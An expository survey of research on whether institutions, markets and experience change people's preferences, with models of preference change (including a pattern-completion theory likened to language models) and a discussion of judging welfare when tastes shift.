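Institutions also shape preferences through norms, because they determine how often people meet again and whether they benefit from a good reputation. Buyers of raw rubber in Thailand traditionally could not judge its quality at the time of sale, so they dealt with the same growers for years. Buyers of rice could check the quality on the spot and traded with strangers. In 1994 Peter Kollock reproduced this contrast in the laboratory and found that people trusted their trading partners more when quality was uncertain. Bowles similarly argues that because a contract can't specify everything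 an employee will do, employers have a reason to care about workers' values and may try to change them.

The work people do may also shape what they value in the rest of their lives. Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler followed American men for ten years and found that those whose jobs let them use their own judgement came to value self-direction more. This is better evidence of a lasting effect than Breer and Locke's short experiment with tasks, although the men's values may also have influenced which jobs they chose.

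Finally, institutions can change how children learn values, through schools and child-rearing. In 1959 Herbert Barry, Irvin Child and Margaret Bacon compared about 100 mostly non-industrial societies and found that farmers and herders tended to train children to be obedient and responsible, while hunters and fishers put more weight on independence and achievement. Other differences between the societies may explain this pattern, and such comparisons can't rule that out. Bowles says that little of the evidence for his five effects would persuade a confirmed sceptic.

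Hoff and Stiglitz (2015), in *Striving for Balance in Economics*, give an example in which a changed preference is hard to distinguish from a changed reading of the situation. Fred is scrupulously honest or less so, depending on the cues around him. After he works for years at a bank where colleagues tolerate the cheating of clients, more situations bring out his dishonest side. The change in Fred is lasting, but it may be mainly in how he interprets situations. Bowles would count it as a change in preferences if it followed Fred to his next job.

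### Sharing money with strangers

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, tested whether economic life affects how people treat others by running experiments in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, usually about a day's wage or more, with an anonymous partner. If the partner rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so a selfish proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

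| Society | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |

University students usually offer 40 to 45% of the money in an ultimatum game. Offers were higher on average in societies that were more involved in markets, and in those where people gained more from working together. Fear of rejection can't fully explain these offers, because the Hadza gave away 20% of the money and the Tsimane 32% in a dictator game, where the other player could not refuse.

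Play in the games often resembled everyday life. The Orma of Kenya compared one game, in which players contributed to a common fund, to *harambee*, their custom of collecting money for projects such as schools. They contributed 58% on average, and everyone gave something. The Au and the neighbouring Gnau sometimes rejected offers of more than half. In their societies, accepting a large gift creates an obligation to the giver, which probably explains the rejections.

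These parallels suggest that people likened the game to a familiar situation and followed the rule for that situation. An individual's wealth, age or dealings with markets did not consistently predict how they played. If trading had gradually made each trader fairer, we would expect a clearer difference between neighbours who traded a lot and those who traded little.

A second round of experiments did find such a link. For *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Henrich and 13 co-authors ran games with 2,148 people in 15 populations, ten of them new. They measured involvement in markets by the share of a household's calories that it bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. When this share was 20 percentage points higher, offers were about 2 to 3.4 points higher. The pattern was similar for community averages and individual households. Muslims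 and Christians also offered roughly 6 to 10 points more than others, though this result was less consistent across games.

Henrich's team argues that cash and anonymity lead people to apply their local norms for dealing with strangers. In a later essay, Henrich says the games don't measure generosity to family or loyalty to friends. A Machiguenga man who offers a stranger a quarter of the money may be as generous to his brother as any American is to his. Markets may therefore have given people a rule for cash dealings with strangers without making them kinder in general. The team thinks people come to internalise such rules, which is plausible, but the games can't show it. They also can't show that markets came first, since trade is easier where people already treat strangers fairly.

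### Fines for late parents

In 2000 Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported an experiment in ten private day-care centres in Haifa. Parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3 at the time, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals roughly doubled. Twelve weeks later, the centres removed the fine, but lateness stayed at the higher level for the study's last four weeks. The other four centres saw no similar rise in lateness.

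Economists call this crowding out, because the payment seems to have displaced parents' reluctance to inconvenience the teacher. The effect lasted after the fine ended, which makes it look like a change in preferences, since the incentives had returned to what they were. But Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations that don't require one. Parents may have been unsure what would happen if they were often late, and learned from the small fine that the consequences were mild. They would still know this after the fine ended. Alternatively, the fine may have led parents to see the teacher's extra time as a service for sale rather than a favour, and they may have kept seeing it that way when the price returned to zero.

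Of the two experiments, this one gives better evidence of what caused the change, because the same centres behaved differently before and after the fine. It is weaker evidence about preferences, since nobody checked whether the parents became less considerate elsewhere. If they still returned library books on time and apologised to friends for being late, the fine changed only their view of the arrangement with the centre. Four weeks is also too short to tell whether the old courtesy would have returned.

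### East and West Germans

Political systems can shape what people want from the state. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used the division of Germany to study the effect of living under communism. In surveys from 1997 and 2002, people said whether the state or private individuals should be responsible for financial security in unemployment, sickness and old age. Those who had lived in East Germany before reunification favored a larger role for the state than West Germans did, even after the researchers controlled for income and other economic circumstances. The difference was especially large among older people, who had spent more years under communism. It narrowed between the two surveys, and at that pace would take one to two generations to disappear.

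Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed in 2020 that East and West Germans already differed before the country was divided, which makes comparisons between them harder to interpret. Before the Second World War, the regions that later became East Germany had a larger working class, lower church attendance and more women in paid work. The war and the occupying powers then affected the two parts differently. About a fifth of the East's population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and these people were not typical. If those who most disliked state control were the likeliest to leave, the remaining population would have favoured it more on average, even if living under communism had changed nobody's views.

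The larger gap among older people is weaker evidence for Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln's argument than it first appears, because older people also grew up closer to the pre-war culture. The narrowing after reunification is more convincing, because pre-war differences can explain why East Germans began with different views but not why their views then moved towards those of West Germans. It seems likely that the political system affected attitudes, but that the original estimates mix its effect with those of older regional differences and migration.

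These attitudes also include beliefs. East Germans were more likely to say that social conditions, rather than individual effort, determine what people achieve in life. Someone who believes this may want more help for the unemployed without caring about them more than a West German does. The convergence could therefore come partly from East Germans learning how a market economy works.

### Investors who lived through bad markets

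Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel (2011) found a similar effect of personal history on investment. Using surveys of American households from 1960 to 2007, they compared people of different ages in the same year, who faced the same market but had lived through different returns. People who had experienced low stock returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares, and those who did own shares put less of their money into them.

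Recent years mattered more than distant ones. Suppose the weight on each past year falls in a straight line to zero at birth, a simplified form of the pattern that Malmendier and Nagel estimated. Last year then makes up about 6.7% of a 30-year-old's experience and 3.3% of a 60-year-old's. If last year's return was 30 percentage points below normal, the average return the younger person has experienced drops by two points and the older person's by one. A crash should therefore discourage young investors more than older ones.

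Beliefs clearly explain part of this effect. People who had experienced low returns also expected lower returns in future, and someone who expects shares to do badly will avoid them even if she is happy to take risks. The survey question about risk doesn't separate beliefs from willingness to take risks, because respondents reported how much risk they would take to earn higher returns, and their answers depend on how likely they think those returns are.

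The results for bonds also suggest that experience changes people's beliefs about returns. People who had lived through low bond returns were less likely to own bonds. If bad experiences only made people more fearful, they should avoid risky assets in general, not just the kind that had performed badly. Malmendier and Nagel could not rule out a change in risk tolerance as well. To test for one, researchers could offer investors gambles with stated odds, such as a coin toss, where experience of the stock market gives them no information about their chances.

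### Mentors, classmates and competition

Experiments that change children's surroundings at random provide better evidence, because the families don't choose the change. Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2018) studied *Balu und Du*, a German programme that pairs primary-school children with volunteer mentors, mostly university students. The team offered mentors to about 200 randomly chosen children from disadvantaged families and compared them with nearly 400 similar children. Mentor and child usually met once a week for a year to cook, play or visit places.

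The researchers measured prosociality, a readiness to help and trust others, by combining children's choices in sharing games, their answers to questions about trust and their mothers' reports of everyday behaviour. *The Formation of Prosociality* (2020) reports that the mentored children became more prosocial and closed the gap with children from better-off families. The effect remained two years after the programme ended.

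This evidence meets Bowles's test better than the fines or the games in small-scale societies, because the mentors had left and the change appeared in several kinds of behaviour. But mentored children may have learned what adults like to see, or mothers grateful for the help may have described their children more favourably. The second problem is less likely to affect the children's choices in the games. The researchers think that children learned from kind role models and from the close attention they received, but the programme supplied both, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

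Gautam Rao's 2019 study of schools in Delhi comes close to a random experiment. From 2007, a policy required many elite private schools to give 20% of their places to poor children, free of charge. The policy applied only to new intakes, so Rao could compare wealthy pupils who had poor classmates with slightly older pupils at the same schools who didn't. He also made comparisons with schools that introduced the change at other times or not at all. Some schools formed study groups by alphabetical order, so chance largely determined which wealthy children worked closely with poor ones.

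Wealthy pupils with poor classmates were more likely to volunteer for a charity. In dictator games they gave more to both poor children and other wealthy children, so the effect was not limited to sympathy for the poor. The wealthy pupils' school results changed little overall.

Rao's most informative test was a relay race in which wealthy pupils chose teammates from a group that included poor children from another school. The pupils first watched the runners sprint, so they knew who was fast, and they knew they would spend time socialising with the teammates they picked. About 6% chose a slower wealthy runner over a faster poor one when the prize was 500 rupees, and almost a third did when it was 50 rupees. Having had poor classmates reduced such discrimination by about 12 percentage points.

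The pupils knew how fast each runner was, so beliefs about ability can't easily explain the result. But their beliefs about what poor children are like as company may have changed. A pupil who has learned that poor children are fun to play with might choose them even if what she wants from a friend hasn't changed. The increased giving to wealthy children fits a change in preferences better, because the pupils had little new to learn about them.

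Surroundings can also make people less generous. Fabian Kosse, Ranjita Rajan and Michela Tincani studied a Chilean programme that guaranteed university places to the best pupils at disadvantaged secondary schools. The government chose the participating schools at random, and their pupils spent two years competing with their classmates. At the end of the two years, they were less prosocial than pupils at other schools, and they still were four years later. By then the competition was over, so they were no longer just responding to its incentives. Along with the mentoring trial, this is some of the best evidence that institutions can change people's motives as well as their behaviour, although the programme may also have changed the pupils' later lives in ways that sustained the effect.

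Young adults' preferences may change less. *The College Melting Pot* (2024) studies how the culture of fellow students affects what women want from a job. The estimated change in how much they valued flexible hours was only 2.7% of a standard deviation, and the change in how much they valued pay was not significant. Age may not explain the difference, though, because most fellow students have far less contact with one another than a child has with a mentor who visits every week.

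## Models of choice without a fixed utility function

Experiments such as the German mentoring trial suggest that people's motives can change. But a model in which anything may change at any time predicts nothing, so theorists who give up a fixed ranking of goods usually hold something else fixed. Stigler and Becker kept a fixed ranking of commodities such as music appreciation. Later theorists hold other things fixed, and one theory from 2026 is meant to work without a built-in ranking.

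### Reasons that start to matter

People usually prefer one option to another because of its properties. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, derive a person's preferences from her motivating reasons, which are the properties that matter to her, and a "weighing relation" that ranks combinations of them. She prefers *x* to *y* when

*P*(*x*) ∩ *M* ranks above *P*(*y*) ∩ *M*

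where *P*(*x*) is the set of properties *x* has, *M* is the set of properties that matter to her, and ∩ picks out what the two sets share. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, suggest that preferences change when a property enters or leaves *M*.

Suppose a woman is choosing between steak, which is tasty and comes from an animal, and beans, which have neither property. Her weighing relation ranks "tasty" above "neither", and "neither" above "tasty and from an animal". While she gives no thought to animals, she orders the steak. After visiting a farm, she starts to care where her food comes from and orders the beans. Her weighing relation hasn't changed, and she hasn't learned anything new about the menu, since she always knew that steak was meat.

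The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz compares Dietrich and List's model with multi-attribute utility theory, a standard tool of decision analysis that also describes options by lists of attributes. Dietrich and List add that the list can change. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List 2016) uses the model to explain why people choose differently in different settings. For instance, players may care more about fairness when a game is called "Community Game" than when it is called "Wall Street Game". A property can also belong to the setting. A guest who would happily take a cake from a full plate may refuse the last one because it matters to him that it is the last.

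The model rules out some changes in preference. If two dishes differ only in that one burns the mouth, a person who avoids the burn can become indifferent to it but can never come to seek it. To describe someone who has come to love chilli, we would need a second property, such as excitement, that has begun to matter to her. Modellers could explain almost anything if they could add properties after seeing what people choose, so they have to settle the list in advance.

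### A preference about preferences

In Dietrich and List's model, a property can start to matter for any reason. Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2023), in *Revealed deliberate preference change*, ask when such changes appear to come from a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have. They imagine an observer who knows each option's attributes and sees how a person ranks the options in every period. If the person strictly prefers one of two options that differ in a single attribute, that attribute must be relevant to her.

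Boissonnet and colleagues impose two conditions. First, a person's ranking of the options may change only when the set of attributes she considers relevant changes. This implies a fixed ordering of attribute combinations, much like the weighing relation. Second, after reconsidering some attributes, she may revise that decision only if she also changes her mind about an attribute she did not reconsider the first time.

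Suppose a recruiter looks at education, experience and gender. At first only gender affects her decisions, and later only experience does. She could have settled on any combination of gender and experience, and she chose experience alone. Under the second condition, she can then return to gender only if she has also begun to count education. The condition rules out the three other sets of attributes that omit education and allows the four that include it. A recruiter who ignores gender only while her manager is watching would violate the condition, because she would return to gender without counting education.

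The two conditions hold if and only if the person acts as though she were choosing the best preferences available to her, according to an unchanging meta-preference. If she could adopt any preferences, she would pick her favourite ones immediately and never change again, so Boissonnet and colleagues assume that she can reconsider only the attributes she is aware of. They also assume that she doesn't foresee changing her preferences again.

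The order in which people become aware of things can then affect the preferences they end up with. In one application, two voters start with identical preferences and hear the same two facts about a politician. The first learns that he is corrupt before learning his party, and holds the corruption against him. The second already knows that he belongs to her party when she learns that he is corrupt, and decides that corruption is irrelevant. If the voters only updated their beliefs correctly, they would agree once they had heard both facts, so a researcher could test the model by randomising the order.

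However, passing the test would not show that anyone had deliberated. A recruiter who did whatever her industry considered respectable might satisfy both conditions without any view about which preferences she should have.

### Choosing a worldview

Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, study people who do look ahead. A person adopts a worldview, which determines how she judges her experiences, and knows that a different worldview would lead her to act differently. She values a future action at

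(1 − *λ*) × (its value under her future worldview) + *λ* × (its value under her present worldview)

where *λ* lies between 0 and 1. A low *λ* means that she has a flexible mindset and gives more weight to how she will see things then. She may also mix worldviews, in which case she takes a weighted average of their judgments. She chooses her next worldview freely but can't bind her later selves.

An invented example shows how this can produce gradual change. A woman with an ambitious worldview is considering an easygoing one, under which she would enjoy any job more:

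| Worldview | Full-time work | Part-time work |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 1 | −3 |
| Easygoing | 4 | 6 |

Suppose *λ* is 0.5. If she becomes fully easygoing, she will work part-time, which she currently values at 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−3) = 1.5 per period, compared with 1 if she stays as she is. She does better still by first becoming two-thirds easygoing. She would then value both kinds of work at 3 and could continue full-time, an outcome she currently values at 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. A period later, now less ambitious, she becomes fully easygoing and goes part-time.

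In the cases with two worldviews and two actions that Bernheim and colleagues analysed, people always end up with a single pure worldview, either at once or in steps. Bernheim and colleagues also considered people who wrongly expect each change of worldview to be their last. If, for every action they might take, there is a worldview that would lead them to choose it and make them enjoy it more than any other worldview would, such people can't cycle between worldviews, because each change leaves them happier than before.

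### A compromise that lasts

Bernheim and colleagues conjectured that people with inflexible mindsets would also end up with pure worldviews in more general settings. Liu (2026), in *Persistent Mixed Worldviews in the Theory of Chosen Preferences*, disproved this in September with an example that has just one more action:

| Worldview | Compromise | Extreme A | Extreme B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | −3 |
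| Second | 0 | −3 | 1 |

We might think of the worldviews as those of two political camps, and the actions as staying at home or joining one camp's protests. Someone who holds the two worldviews in equal measure values each protest at (1 − 3)/2 = −1, so she stays at home. If she converted to the first worldview, she would join its protests and enjoy them at 1, but her present self still values them at −1. Conversion is therefore worth

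(1 − *λ*) × 1 + *λ* × (−1) = 1 − 2*λ*

per period, compared with 0 for the compromise. If *λ* is 0.25, conversion is worth 0.5, and she joins one of the camps within a period. If *λ* is 0.75, it is worth −0.5, and she stays at home for good. At exactly 0.5 either can happen. Someone who already held a pure worldview would keep it at any value of *λ*, so the result depends on where a person starts.

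She doesn't drift towards either camp because staying at home is worth 0 under both political worldviews, so she would gain nothing from a partial change. The ambitious woman drifted towards an easier life because becoming a little more easygoing made full-time work more enjoyable. Liu proves that a mixture of worldviews can last only if at least two worldviews tie for the highest valuation of the action it leads to. If staying at home were worth 0.01 under the first worldview instead of 0, any equilibrium would eventually lead her to a pure worldview. But as that difference shrinks, the probability that she continues to stay at home for any given length of time approaches 1. The exact tie may therefore not matter much in practice, since a person could live her whole life without reaching a pure worldview.

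Liu extends the example to *n* worldviews, each of which values its own extreme action at 1 and every other extreme at −*M*. Starting from an equal mixture, the compromise lasts when *λ* exceeds

*n* / ((*n* − 1)(1 + *M*))

With two worldviews and *M* = 3, this gives the threshold of 0.5. If *M* rises to 9, the threshold falls to 0.2, so even people with fairly flexible mindsets stay with the compromise. In this model, people can stay with the compromise more easily when each camp finds the other's actions more repugnant.

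All these results depend on comparing utility between worldviews. As Liu points out, adding a constant to every payoff under one worldview can change which worldview a person adopts. It would not change what she does once she holds either worldview in its pure form, so we can't learn from the behavior of committed members of the two camps whether the compromise is worth the same to both. The theory needs evidence about how people move between worldviews or how happy they are in each.

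### Past choices that change later ones

Economists who study large numbers of choices usually treat them as partly random, because they can't observe each person's preferences. In the standard approach, called dynamic random utility, preferences may change over time, but nothing people do affects how they change. Past choices still help to predict later ones, because they are evidence of a person's preferences. For example, an investor who bought risky shares last year is probably comfortable with risk, and so will tend to buy them again.

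*Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (Pramanik, August 2026) proposes a second connection, in which people infer from public behaviour how preferences are distributed, and this inference affects both what they want now and how their preferences develop. For example, investors who see heavy trading may conclude that other investors are feeling bold and become bolder themselves.

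Pramanik proves that exogenous preferences cannot generate some of the behaviour that endogenous preferences produce. Take two groups of 100 investors, each with 50 bold people, who always buy a risky asset, and 50 cautious ones, who normally don't. If preferences are exogenous, 50 people buy in each group, whatever mood the market seems to be in. Now suppose one group sees signs that most investors are bold, and 20 of its cautious members buy as well. That group now has 70 buyers and the other has 50, although both have the same mix of people and the same options. Alternatively, the signs may have no immediate effect, but a year later ten of the group's cautious investors have become bold, so 60 of its members buy even when both groups see the same signs. Either pattern is incompatible with dynamic random utility.

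The theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because dynamic random utility excludes this kind of feedback by definition. The theorem is also hard to apply to ordinary records, because the inferred distribution and the mix of people always match as events unfold in the model. The records therefore never show the same mix of people under two different inferred distributions. A researcher would have to vary the inferred distribution separately, perhaps by showing randomly chosen investors different reports about the market, but the reports might also teach investors something about the asset.

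The first pattern does not require a change in taste either. Cautious investors with a fixed wish to follow the crowd would behave the same way, just as Duesenberry's families respond to their neighbours' spending. The second pattern is better evidence of changed preferences, because it persists after the difference in signs disappears.

Each of these theories keeps a fixed ranking or utility function somewhere:

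| Theory | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Dietrich and List | Which properties matter | The ranking of combinations of properties |
| Boissonnet and colleagues | Which attributes are relevant | The ordering of attributes and the meta-preference |
| Bernheim and colleagues | The person's worldview | The payoffs under each worldview |
| Pramanik | People's preferences and their inferred distribution | The utility function that takes both as inputs, and the rules by which preferences develop |

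### Choice as completing a pattern

In March 2026, Leibo and colleagues proposed a theory of choice without a fixed preference ranking, in which people act by predicting what someone like them would do. In this theory, the mind contains something like a large language model, a program trained to continue text, that has absorbed the patterns of the person's culture. A person notices her situation, recalls relevant memories and completes the pattern with an action.

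Suppose Alice sees an apple and a banana, and remembers that she is hungry and likes apples. The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that a friend asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. Remembering a ban on apples would work in the same way, but in many more situations. If there were a plate in place of the banana, she wouldn't need to remember not to eat it, because she would know that from the general knowledge she has absorbed.

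People can decide what to do by working through a series of questions. Leibo and colleagues focus mainly on a series from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen: what sort of situation is this, what sort of person am I, and what does someone like me do in a situation like this? Listing the options and picking the one with the best expected result is another series, which people learn and use where others expect it. For example, managers learn to provide a cost-benefit analysis for big decisions because they may get into trouble without one.

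The team cites a study of Hadza bow makers in Tanzania as evidence that skilled behaviour need not come from calculation. The makers' bows worked well for hunting, but the makers didn't understand some of the design trade-offs. Most explained their choices by saying things like "it is the Hadza way".

On this account, a man who says he is the kind of person who likes rock music has inferred this from what he remembers doing and from the people around him, much as Bem's man did about brown bread. He is not reporting a ranking stored in his head. With different early experiences, he might have acquired an equally consistent taste for something else.

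The theory holds some things fixed, at least for a while. Leibo and colleagues assume that adults who share a language and culture have nearly the same prediction network, which changes slowly, so most differences between them come from their memories. Someone can stop following a rule she has only memorised as soon as she thinks of an excuse, but a rule she has practised until it is automatic changes only through repetition.

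### Taboos, familiarity and monogamy

Leibo and colleagues say their theory explains taboos on harmless foods, among other things, more naturally than utility models do. A utility model has to include some reward for avoiding the food or some penalty for eating it. In their pattern-completion theory, people can avoid the food simply because they have heard a rule against it and seen others enforce that rule.

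The theory also suggests that when people leave a religion that forbids pork, those who merely knew the rule should soon start eating pork, while those who followed it for decades should keep avoiding pork until they have eaten it repeatedly, even if they find the arguments against the ban convincing. This prediction is useful, but a simple model of habit makes much the same one.

The theory only weakly explains the second example, familiarity. Frequent encounters with something might make choosing it a more likely continuation, but that doesn't explain why people like it more, or why liking may fall again after many exposures. The theory also begins with someone who already has a language and a culture, so it does little to explain why infants show less dislike of carrot after being exposed to the flavour in the womb.

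The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that people seem to approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. Pattern completion fits this well. On that account, someone who lives a certain way, among others who do the same, concludes that she is the sort of person who believes in living that way. The gradual convergence of East and West German attitudes after reunification could be another case, if preferences changed and not only beliefs. But some people live monogamously and come to reject monogamy. Leibo and colleagues allow for reformers, whose demands they trace to identity, so their theory is compatible with both approval and rejection. Mackie's observation is therefore weak support for it unless the theory can predict who will approve and who will reject.

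### Does one mechanism predict more?

Leibo and colleagues argue that if their theory and utility theory explain the same facts, we should prefer theirs because it is simpler. They say utility theory needs two assumptions: that people maximise something, and that they have a particular utility function, which the modeller must supply for each situation. Their theory needs only pattern completion.

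Counting assumptions in this way is misleading. The simple version of Becker and Murphy's model uses four numbers to determine when a good is addictive, whereas a large language model contains billions, learned from more text than anyone could read. The modeller must also decide what the person remembers and which questions the person asks herself. Those decisions can affect the result as much as the choice of a utility function, and writing them in English instead of algebra doesn't make them less arbitrary.

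Leibo and colleagues also claim too easily that their theory explains the same facts as utility theory, since they can reproduce whatever utility theory predicts by saying that people have learned to behave like utility maximisers. If a shopper buys less when the price rises, she has followed that script, and if she doesn't, she has followed another. Because the theory fits either result, it makes no prediction unless it specifies beforehand which script she will use.

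Suppose an experiment has four possible outcomes. A rigid theory assigns one of them a probability of 85% and the others 5% each, while a flexible theory assigns 25% to all four. If the 85% outcome occurs, the evidence favours the rigid theory by 3.4 to 1 (85/25). If any other outcome occurs, it favours the flexible theory by 5 to 1 (25/5). The flexible theory therefore loses support whenever the rigid theory's main prediction is correct, even though both theories can explain that outcome.

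Utility theory is also hard to test when its defenders explain a change in behaviour by consumption capital that nobody has measured. Pattern completion may be easier to test, because researchers can take a finished language model, write down the memories and questions, record its predictions, and then run an experiment on people to see whether the predictions hold.

The theory would be best tested in unfamiliar situations, where a maximiser should work out which option has the highest payoff and a pattern-completer should look for the nearest precedent. Results from economic games in small-scale societies are encouraging for the theory. Players such as the Orma and the Au seem to have considered what sort of situation they were in and followed its usual rule. But these results were known two decades before the theory was proposed, so it has only explained them after the fact. Correctly predicting,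 from a description of a society's daily life, how people there would play such games for the first time would be much stronger evidence.

In a 2025 study that Eddie Harmon-Jones cites in defence of dissonance theory, Steven Lehr and colleagues had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then evaluate him. Its evaluations moved towards the position taken in the essay, and moved further when it was offered a choice, as dissonance theory traditionally predicts of people. GPT-4o works by continuing text, so the experiment shows that pattern completion can produce this behaviour, but not that people produce it in the same way.

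The shift might vanish in a new conversation, because the essay was still part of the text that GPT-4o was continuing, and praise is a natural continuation of praise. This possibility weakens the claim that the model had acquired a lasting attitude. It is less of a problem for Leibo and colleagues, who think that people's attitudes also depend on what they have just said and thought.

A bigger problem is that GPT-4o showed an effect of choice, while the 39-laboratory replication detected none in students. Textbooks had reported such an effect for decades, so GPT-4o, which was trained on published writing, may have reproduced what psychologists wrote about people instead of what people do. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different topics. But the theory uses language models as stand-ins for people who share a culture, and models that repeat the culture's mistakes about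 human behaviour will make bad predictions wherever those mistakes matter. Researchers should therefore test the theory on experiments that nobody has yet run or written about.

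## Judging welfare when preferences change

Economists usually say that a policy makes people better off if it gives them more of what they want. But a policy can change what people want, and then the verdict may depend on whether we use the preferences they had before it or after it. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table.

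Mattauch and Hepburn (2016), in *Climate policy when preferences are endogenous*, give the example of a planner designing a new urban district. People who move from a city with good public transport to one built around cars tend to own fewer cars there, so the old city seems to have affected their tastes as well as their options. The planner can't avoid influencing tastes by doing nothing, because the existing streets shape them too.

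Suppose she can build either wide roads or tram lines, and the people who grow up in the district will score the two plans out of ten like this:

| Residents who grew up with | Score for roads | Score for trams |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 8 | 5 |
| Trams | 4 | 7 |

Whichever she builds, the residents will be glad that she did. With different effects on taste, they could regret either one:

| Residents who grew up with | Score for roads | Score for trams |
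|---|---|---|
| Roads | 5 | 8 |
| Trams | 7 | 4 |

If the city responds to the regret by switching plans, the next generation will want to switch back. Construction will never end, even though residents will approve of every change.

Some evidence supports the first pattern. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) describes how people protested when Ljubljana announced a car-free centre in 2007, but approved of it once it existed. In *Endogenous Green Preferences*, Vora and Zappala used surveys from 38 countries and found that people who lived under stricter environmental policies in early adulthood were more supportive of such policies later in life. In both cases, people may have learned that the policies worked better than they had feared. If so, their later judgment is better informed and is clearly the one to use.

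Herbert Gintis raised the problem in 1974 in a paper on education, which helps to form the preferences that people later bring to their jobs. According to Albert and Hahnel, he held that endogenous preferences make the fundamental theorems of welfare economics false. The first theorem is that, under ideal conditions, competitive markets reach an outcome where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Reaching such an outcome is less of an achievement if the market helped to form the preferences by which we judge gains and losses.

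Albert and Hahnel think economists can correct for this as they already do for training, by counting an activity's effect on later satisfaction among its costs and benefits. To do so, they must measure satisfaction before and after a change of taste on a single scale. People's choices reveal only how each group ranks the two plans, not whether an 8 from someone raised with roads represents more satisfaction than a 7 from someone raised with trams.

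### Earlier preferences, later preferences, or both

The planner could go by the preferences people have now. This respects the people who have to live through the change, but it favors whatever they are used to. Von Weizsäcker expects majorities to reject many changes they would later welcome, and he credits entrepreneurs with introducing products that most people would have turned down beforehand. Present preferences are also little help in planning a district that will last a century, since most of its residents are not yet born.

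If she goes by later preferences instead, any policy that wins people over will pass, including successful propaganda. A government could meet this standard by teaching people to want less instead of giving them more. The standard also can't be used to rank roads and trams in the first table, because each would win its residents' approval.

A more cautious planner might count a change as an improvement only if people prefer it both before and after. Propaganda for something nobody wanted would then fail. But this standard gives no verdict in either table, and where it does give verdicts, they can lead in a circle. Von Weizsäcker shows this with three baskets of goods:

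| Basket the person is used to | Ranks first | Ranks second | Ranks third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

Suppose someone used to A prefers B to A, and still does once she is used to B. Suppose the same is true of moving from B to C and from C to A. She would then approve of each of the three changes both before and after making it, yet end up back at A.

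### When improvements cannot lead in a circle

Von Weizsäcker responds by asking when such circles are impossible. He calls preferences adaptive if a person who prefers *y* to *x* while used to *x* always prefers *y* to *x* once used to *y* as well. Getting used to an improvement then never makes her want to undo it. This definition is broader than the usual one, and even fixed preferences satisfy it.

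The preferences in the circular example do too, so he adds further conditions. A very small change in the baskets or in her tastes must not reverse a strict preference, and having more of every good must be better. The last main condition concerns indifference curves, which join baskets that a person likes equally. If two sets of tastes give different curves through the same basket, the curves must not meet anywhere else. With more than two goods, he needs one more technical assumption. Under these conditions, a series of improvements never returns to its starting point. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, von Weizsäcker (2014) states that improvements never run in a circle if and only if preferences are adaptive.

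This can rank baskets even when a person always favours the one she has, as with the fading habit, in which she needs 80% of what she consumed of each good last period. Suppose she judges a basket by multiplying the amounts left over after she has met those needs. If she is used to 50 units of each good, she needs 40 of each, so she will refuse a basket of 90 and 30. If she is used to 90 and 30, she needs 72 units of the first good, so she will refuse 50 and 50.

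She could nevertheless get from 50 and 50 to 90 and 30 in 20 equal percentage steps, each of which she would welcome at the time. No series of welcome steps leads back, because every step she welcomes raises the product of the two quantities, which is 2,500 for the first basket and 2,700 for the second. The second basket is therefore better by von Weizsäcker's standard.

That product is her long-run utility function, and Pollak (1978), in *Endogenous tastes in demand and welfare analysis*, was sceptical of drawing conclusions about welfare from functions of this kind. The woman never uses the product to rank baskets. It only shows which baskets she could reach by small steps. Another reason for caution is that a patient advertiser could use small steps to lead someone to a basket she would have refused if offered it directly.

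Whether people's preferences are adaptive is a separate question. Von Weizsäcker offers the success of Western societies over several centuries as "proof" that they are (the quotation marks are his). This is weak evidence, because an economy can grow while some of its people's tastes cycle, as fashions do. People who tire of whatever they have, like the preschool children who got bored with their vegetables, don't fit the definition of adaptive preferences.

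### Informed preferences

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi proposed counting only a person's "true" preferences, meaning those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He also excluded malicious preferences such as sadism and envy. Philosophers call this kind of filtering "laundering" preferences.

Laundering works well when a preference rests on a mistake, for example when someone opposes trams because she wrongly thinks they are dangerous. It does not help if both groups in the first table know everything about both plans and still disagree. Robert Sugden and others have objected that it assumes a perfectly rational person inside each of us, whose preferences would emerge if we removed the errors.

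In 2016 Douglas Bernheim, who later co-wrote the theory of chosen worldviews, tried to respect people's choices without assuming that true preferences exist. He thinks it more likely that people construct their preferences when they have to choose. He therefore separates direct judgments, about things people want for their own sake, from indirect ones, about ways of getting them. A woman who prefers apples to pears may pick the wrong box because she has forgotten what is inside. Economists should ignore that choice, but they have no grounds for overruling her preference for apples.

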